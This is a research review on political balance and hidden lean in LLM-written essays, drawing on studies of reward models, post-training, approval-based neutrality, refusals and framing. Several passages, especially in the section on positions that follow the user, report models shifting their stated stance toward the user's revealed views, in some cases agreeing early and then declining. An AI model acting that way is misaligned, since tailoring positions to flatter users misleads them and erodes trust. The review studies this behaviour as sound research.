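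The researchers also tested length, lists, jargon and flattery in the same way. Averaged over these four features and vagueness, the correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose answers with these features, and the reward model was clearly more likely to. When the researchers trained reward models on extra examples in which the vague answer was rejected, the models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points.

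A reward model can learn to score vague answers higher than most of its raters would, for example because the vague answers in its training data happened to be good in other ways. Bland text from a language model therefore doesn't necessarily reflect what people like. Developers who want firmer essays may have to correct the reward model as well as give raters better instructions.

But the questions in this test were mostly about research on language processing, where a specific answer is more useful. Readers of opinion essays might accept broad claims more readily. A specific essay can also end without taking a side, as in "Free travel would cost the city £40 million and fill 9,000 empty seats, and residents must decide whether that is worth it."

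To test this directly, researchers could take essays that end firmly, rewrite only the last paragraph so that it credits both sides, and have reward models and people choose between the two versions. The topics should include harmless ones, such as salt shakers. If the balanced versions were chosen more often on those topics too, it would be hard to attribute the preference to a rule about politics.

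### Confident sentences and weak positions

If training penalised hedging words and rewarded claims that few readers would reject, the resulting essays would state weak positions in confident sentences. For example, "Cities must weigh fairness against cost when they set fares" contains no hedge, and hardly anyone could disagree with it.

This hypothesis fits the scarcity of hedges in Jiang and Hyland's GPT-4 essays and the weaker stances that Kim and colleagues found in newer models' essays. But neither study measured both hedges and stance strength, and the models are three years apart, so these results don't show whether the same essays have both few hedges and weaker stances.

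The hypothesis also helps explain why GPT-4o mini often included an opposing point in Röttger and colleagues' test even when the prompt named a side. A habit of style would persist under such prompts.

Bakhshi found that recent models write phrases like "deeply nuanced" twice as often as people do. This is harder to explain, since these phrases sound hesitant. Training may not penalize them as it does "I'm not sure" because a writer can say "This is a complex question" without admitting ignorance.

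The pattern across topics is mixed evidence that training rewards broadly acceptable text. If it does, models should take one side where most people agree and be balanced where they don't. GPT-4o mini's consistent support for helping the homeless and its neutral texts on the ethics of abortion fit this prediction. Its equally consistent support for gender-inclusive language doesn't, because Americans disagree about it. That support would fit if the raters who trained the model favoured such language more than the public does, but this is a guess.

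The wide gap between GPT and Grok in the Swedish study is also a problem for a purely stylistic explanation. It seems more likely that the two companies wanted different things, although their raters' tastes could in principle differ this much.

### Before and after post-training

Jiang and Hyland trace the missing markers to next-word prediction rather than post-training. If they are right, a base model (a text predictor before post-training) should already write this way, whereas if post-training is responsible, the style should change when it begins.

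Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, made a comparison of this kind with short stories. They used two families of openly available models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used the base model of the other family to measure the surprise of each token, −ln p, where p is the probability that the base model gave that token based on the text before it.

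Post-training made the stories more predictable in both model families. For Zephyr, average surprise fell from 2.105 to 1.581 (25%) after the first stage of post-training, so the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. For OLMo-2, average surprise fell by 9%. Both base models had already learned to predict the next word and wrote less predictably, so training on next-word prediction alone can't explain how predictable these stories became.

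But predictable text can still contain hedges or state a firm position. "I think that" is one of the most predictable phrases in a student essay, and so is "In conclusion, I strongly believe". The study shows that post-training changes style a lot, but not that it produces the particular style people complain about.

It also raises doubts about whether reward is the right explanation, because nearly all of the fall in surprise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on example answers often narrows the range of meanings in a model's text. A model might then write balanced essays because its examples were balanced, whether or not any rater preferred balance.

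Other evidence points to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which preference training reduced the variety of a model's answers, while training on examples preserved it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions. Preference training had an effect even in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study when they used another measure, which compared how well a family's fully trained model and its base model predicted each story. By that measure, the stories became more predictable for the trained model at the preference stage too.

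Both kinds of training may contribute, and which matters more could depend on the developer's data. *Character-Name Concentration* also describes a clear case of copying, in which researchers traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A search of the example essays in similar data could show how many balanced endings were available for a model to copy.

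Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested the models as judges, because developers now use language models to rank answers. If post-training made a model favor predictable writing, its rankings could make the next model even more predictable. They found little evidence of such an effect. When the models picked the better of two stories, post-training raised the preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point in every case, though the data are compatible with a rise of about five points for the most unequal pairs. The models in both families have only seven billion parameters, so larger judges may behave differently.

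Another argument for the prediction theory is that rare words can disappear when a program chooses what to write. Suppose "perhaps" would be right at the start of one sentence in twenty. A program that always chose the most likely word would never write it there, even if it had learned the correct probability. But chat models usually choose at random among the more likely words, which would preserve many of the less common ones. The study cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also found that the loss of variety came from the probabilities, not from how the program chose words.

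A model that predicts student essays well should also write "I" about as often as students do, but GPT-4 almost never wrote it. The academic role in the prompt could be part of the reason, and post-training is the other obvious possible cause.

The same student essays could provide a better test. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, but they can continue a text, so researchers could give a base model and the chat model built from it the first two sentences of each essay and have both write the rest. If the base model used hedges about as often as the students and the chat model used far fewer, post-training would be the cause. If both used few, Jiang and Hyland's explanation would be right.

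## Can a balanced essay still favour one side?

Neither a neutrality rule nor a habit of style guarantees that an essay treats the two sides equally. A balanced essay could still show a hidden preference through its emphasis. "Preference" here means only a consistent lean in what the model writes, which wouldn't show that the model believes anything.

A writer can favour a side by giving it more words, putting it first, or letting it answer the other side's arguments without a reply. The writer can also give figures and examples for one side and only general worries for the other. Bias in attribution is easier to miss. "Research shows that free buses attract passengers" presents a claim as a finding, while "Critics claim that free buses waste money" presents one as the view of people who have already made up their minds.

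### A balanced essay with a lean

The following essay is an invention, as are the facts in it. It is 149 words long.

> Should the city make its buses free? Supporters and opponents both make fair points. Research shows that free travel fills empty seats. When a neighbouring city dropped its fares in 2019, ridership rose by 40%. A cleaner with two children would save £60 a month, enough for a winter coat. Drivers would no longer sell tickets, so each bus would leave sooner. Teenagers could reach jobs and colleges across the river without asking their parents for a lift. Critics claim that the scheme would cost too much and could put pressure on other services. Some also worry about crowding and antisocial behaviour. However, parking charges could cover the bill, and the council could add 12 buses at the morning peak. Both sides want a city that works for everyone. Whether free travel is worth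 the price depends on what residents value most, and reasonable people will continue to disagree.

The essay includes good points from both sides and ends without a verdict, so an LLM judge would probably label it neutral. But its emphasis favours free buses on every measure in the table.

| Measure | Free buses | Fares |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 82 | 24 |
| Order of the main arguments | First | Second |
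| Replies to the other side | 1 | 0 |
| Figures written in digits | 4 | 0 |
| Sentences that present the argument as someone's claim or worry | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The other 43 words ask the question or credit both sides. Of the 106 words that argue for a side, 77% favour free buses. A simple formula turns any of the counts into a score:

lean = (F − A) / (F + A)

where F is the count for free buses and A the count for fares. Zero means equal treatment, and 1 means that everything favours free buses. The essay scores 0.55 on words and 1 on both figures and replies. It would be a mistake to average these scores, because there is no agreed exchange rate between twenty extra words and an unanswered objection.

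Simple counts can also mislead. "It would cost £40 million a year" is only seven words long but might persuade more readers than the whole first paragraph. The year 2019 counts as a figure although it adds little to the argument. It is also unclear whether a side gains more from coming first or last, though in this essay the case for free buses does both. Adding more vague worries to the second paragraph would improve the word score without making the essay fairer.

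### Framing and declared stance

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, such as cost, fairness or public safety. In 2024, Bang and colleagues proposed measuring what models say about political issues separately from how they say it. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) uses a similar division. For content, it compares models' texts by their frames and by the people, places and institutions they mention most. For style, it looks at how positive or negative the wording is.

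On the rights of religious minorities in Pakistan, Claude emphasised universal fairness, while GPT-4 combined fairness with morality and regulation. Models with more authoritarian stances focused on the state, the Supreme Court and regional bodies, while libertarian-leaning models also covered the experiences of regional minorities. This suggests that a model's emphasis can follow the stance it takes elsewhere.

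Both sides can use the same frame, though. "Fares take most from the poor" and "People who never ride shouldn't have to pay" are both arguments about fairness. A coder would have to record which side each use of a frame supports before the counts could show a preference.

An essay's vocabulary can show a political lean that its framing doesn't. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares models' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, a method researchers had already used on news media. An essay on immigration might give each side equal space but use "undocumented immigrants" throughout, a term more common on the left. The method can't show where the term came from. The model may have learned it from newspapers in its training data or repeated it from the user's request.

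### Answers that both sides approve of

Researchers can also look for a lean by asking people on each side what they think of a text. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. Each answer gets a score from each side, s₁ and s₂. They first rule out any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

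Suppose three answers about bus fares score 0.80 and 0.40, 0.66 and 0.65, and 0.50 and 0.50 with the two sides. The third answer has no gap, but it drops out because the second scores higher with both sides. The second then has the smallest gap and counts as neutral. A developer therefore can't satisfy the definition with an answer that everyone dislikes equally.

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people in the United States and chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as gun control and school vouchers. Each participant stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The answers were about 150 words long and responded to 200 questions, nearly all from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from strongly supportive of a policy to strongly opposed.

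Five models wrote default answers with almost no instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and then condensed the two into a balanced answer, with one paragraph per side and a closing that took no side. The researchers kept the two paragraphs equally long and varied which side came first, so they controlled share of words and order (two of the measures of emphasis) but not attribution or how concrete the evidence was.

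The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means that they agreed.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
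| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, meaning that the liberal side approved of them more. The approval gap was widest for GPT, at 12 points on a 100-point version of the scale, compared with 28 points when GPT deliberately wrote for the liberal side. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues.

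The default answers themselves probably caused most of the 12-point gap, though readers' attitudes could also produce one. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect, and conservatives might also distrust chatbots more than liberals do. But the conservative participants were evidently not marking everything down, since they rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did, and the two groups gave nearly the same score to answers written for their own side.

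The scores don't show whether GPT hid a preference inside balanced text. An answer that argues for gun control can't be told apart by its score from one that describes both sides but gives gun control the better evidence. A default answer could openly take a side, and one participant praised a Grok answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately.

Averages can also hide leans on individual issues. Grok's default answers had a gap of only one point overall, but they leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. The other models' leans also varied by issue. On school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech, most of the five models' default answers got more approval from the conservative side.

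### The price of balance

People approved of the balanced answers only slightly less than answers written for their own side. Approval was six points lower, or about 8%, among both conservatives and liberals. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2% at most. Stray and colleagues take this to suggest that a balanced model could satisfy partisan users too.

The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these losses to readers who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin".

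These scores also suggest how training could reward balance even when raters prefer their own side. If half the raters came from each side, the one-sided answers would average about 0.61 and the balanced answers between 0.68 and 0.69. A developer who rewarded average approval would then get more balanced answers, although neither group liked the balanced answers best.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that high approval doesn't make an answer accurate. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they didn't test whether such objections keep the answers truthful. The participants had signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were younger and more often female than Americans in general.

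### Perceived slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had earlier asked Americans directly about political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, giving 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, which fits GPT's wide gap in the approval study.

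Republicans and Democrats both saw a lean to the left, which is useful evidence that the hostile media effect doesn't explain the result. That effect should have made Democrats see a lean to the right. The result varied more by topic. According to Stanford GSB, Stanford University's business school, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

A short instruction to be neutral reduced the lean people perceived, particularly among Republicans. If the models had a preference, the instruction made it less visible. The two studies also measure different things. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer may have no slant but still win little approval from anyone.

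### How refusals can hide positions

A model may also decline most questions on an issue and still favour one side when it does answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations on five topics. In most conversations, a user revealed a political position over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user asked the question without first revealing a position.

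Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. An essay that sets out the arguments on abortion and ends without choosing would count as a refusal. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position, because the system presented it as its own view. Two LLM judges rated each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

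The next table shows how often each system refused requests about abortion, and the lowest and highest average positions it gave to any group of users.

| System | Refusals | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | – |
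| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | – |

Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude rarely did, except with strongly conservative users, so its averages for the other groups would mean little. GPT took a position in about 93% of its answers, although a GPT model wrote mostly neutral texts in the Swedish writing tasks.

Researchers often score a refusal at the midpoint of the scale, here 5, because the answer seems neutral. The average position then becomes

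average = r × 5 + (1 − r) × m

where r is the share of refusals and m is the average among the remaining answers. Suppose a system refuses 80% of the time, tells liberal users 9 when it does answer, and tells conservative users 1. The averages come out at 5.8 for liberals and 4.2 for conservatives. An eight-point difference has shrunk to 1.6 points, and the overall average is exactly 5 if there are equally many users of each kind.

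DeepSeek comes close to this invented case. It seems moderate when refusals are scored as 5, but the positions it takes range from almost complete prohibition for strongly conservative users to broad legality for liberal ones. Claude's average is also near the middle, although it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else.

An average near the midpoint can also hide changes between versions in what a model tells users. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the averages were 5.10 and 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same group, depending on how often the user had pressed it.

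Leaving refusals out can distort the results, because a system may answer different kinds of users at different rates. Timoneda checked this by scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the link between the user's views and the system's. GPT's answers on abortion still varied with the user's views. The results for the systems that mostly refused could have disappeared, and Claude's results rest on only 65 answers.

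The labels seem fairly dependable. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed in 93.9% of cases, and Timoneda left out the answers on which they disagreed. Both judges were among the systems they were judging, but either judge's labels alone gave the same main results. A human coder checked 700 classifications and came within one point of the judges on 78% of the answers.

### Positions that follow the user

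GPT's answers on abortion show signs of both a fixed hidden view, which would make a model lean the same way for everyone, and simple agreement, which would make it take each user's side. Its average score was 6.79 for users who revealed nothing, 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The user's views moved the average by up to two points, but strong liberals got clear support for legality, while strong conservatives got a compromise rather than agreement.

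Mistral and Grok show stronger signs of a stable lean on this question than DeepSeek does. When Mistral took a position, its averages favoured legality for every group of users, while Grok's favoured restrictions for every group. DeepSeek's averages favoured legality for some groups and restrictions for others. However, Mistral and Grok took a position in few answers, and the midpoint of 5 is the middle of a legal scale, not of public opinion.

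A system can also favour one side before anyone asks for its view. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to users' opening remarks about abortion. Mistral's replies to the last of these remarks averaged 3.65 with strongly conservative users and 8.26 with strongly liberal ones. Mistral then declined to answer most of the direct questions. A researcher who saw only its final answers would miss its earlier agreement with users and would think its lean was more stable than it was.

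Grok behaved differently with strongly liberal users. It argued against them, and its last replies averaged 3.49. A tendency to agree with users can't explain that, but a lean in Grok's training could.

Every system in the audit, including Gemma and Claude, shifted towards the user's opinion when the topic was pineapple on pizza. Since Gemma and Claude can adapt to a user's opinion, Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy. But the test can't show whether a developer planned each difference in how a system responds to different users or whether it emerged in training.

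Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of political topics. They tested ten models on questions about the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the study, they put a short description of the user before an ordinary survey question. Describing the user as liberal rather than conservative shifted the answers of the eight models with usable results by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

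### Other causes of uneven emphasis

The evidence on an issue may favour one side. In Timoneda's audit, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer on climate change to everyone, within 0.2 points of the scientific consensus on a ten-point scale. Giving climate sceptics' views equal weight would be false balance, so favouring one side on such a question can be a sign of accuracy. Grok's answers averaged 9.64 for users who revealed nothing but 6.78 for strong sceptics, although the evidence was the same for both.

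Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, but values and evidence are harder to separate on most political issues. Readers' views on a higher minimum wage, for example, depend partly on whether it leads to job losses. On such issues, a gap in approval can't show whether a model favours a side or is reporting what researchers found.

The wording of the question is another possible cause. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the models' answers differed by 0.74 points on the five-point scale, in the direction the terms suggested. Answers to questions with opposing assumptions built in, such as pressure on public services or benefits to the economy, differed more, by an average of 1.14 points.

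How often did different terms change the side that a model took?

| Share of pairs with opposite positions | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven openly available models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The written answers are closer to essays, and they rarely changed sides. Different terms often changed how strongly a model supported a side without reversing it. A model could therefore still have a stable preference, at least about which side it takes. However, some of the remaining pairs may have contained neutral answers, and the figure of 9.8% that changed sides depends on the judge, with individual LLM judges ranging from 7.8% to 20.5%.

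The closed models also differed from each other. GPT-6 Luna took opposite positions in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. A finding that one company's model follows the user's vocabulary therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Another result suggests that the models may have an underlying lean. Compared with answers to survey questions written to avoid partisan language, wording that favoured the side the researchers had labelled "pro", usually the liberal one, moved the answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. The models may respond less to wording that conflicts with a position they already tend to express, but the pro-side wording may also have been stronger, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

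*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) sorts 88,110 responses by political stance. It reports that measures of bias are often unstable when the prompt changes, but that models trained to follow instructions generally lean further left than models without that training. A single prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how far a model leans, though the average over many prompts can still show which way it leans.

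### How to test for a stable preference

No published study appears to have tested whether the emphasis in balanced essays leans the same way when the question and the user change. Stray and colleagues used questions from people on both sides and still found an average lean in most default answers, so slanted questions from one side are unlikely to be the whole cause. However, they didn't vary what the user revealed. Timoneda varied this, but mostly asked for direct answers and used only one script per topic.

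A proper test would ask each question in opposite forms. Suppose a model writes essays on whether a city should abolish bus fares, and 60% of the words that argue for a side favour free buses. When the question is whether the city should keep its fares, that share falls to 45%. The average is 52.5%, so in this invented example the model leans towards free buses by 2.5 points, and the form of the question moves the share by 7.5 points in either direction. A researcher who asked only about abolishing fares would report a lean of ten points, 7.5 of which came from the form of the question.

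Such a small lean would take many essays to detect. If the share of words varied between essays with a standard deviation of ten points, the average of 64 independent essays would have a standard error of 1.25 points. A lean of 2.5 points would then be just statistically significant at the 5% level. With only ten essays, the lean would have to be much larger to reach that level.

The researchers would also need several paraphrases of each question and users with different views. A stable preference could vary in strength but should favour the same side each time. If the essays favoured free buses for a user without a car and fares for a motorist, the model would be adapting to its readers. If they favoured free buses for both users across the paraphrases, neither the question's wording nor the user's views would be a likely explanation.

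Uneven evidence could still be a cause. To test for this, researchers could give the model briefs about an invented city, each with the same number of findings for free buses as for fares. The strongest finding would support free buses in half of the briefs and fares in the other half. Essays that followed only the evidence would change their emphasis when the strongest finding changed sides. If the essays kept giving free buses more space, firmer attribution and the last reply, even when the better evidence supported fares, a preference for free buses would be the most plausible explanation.
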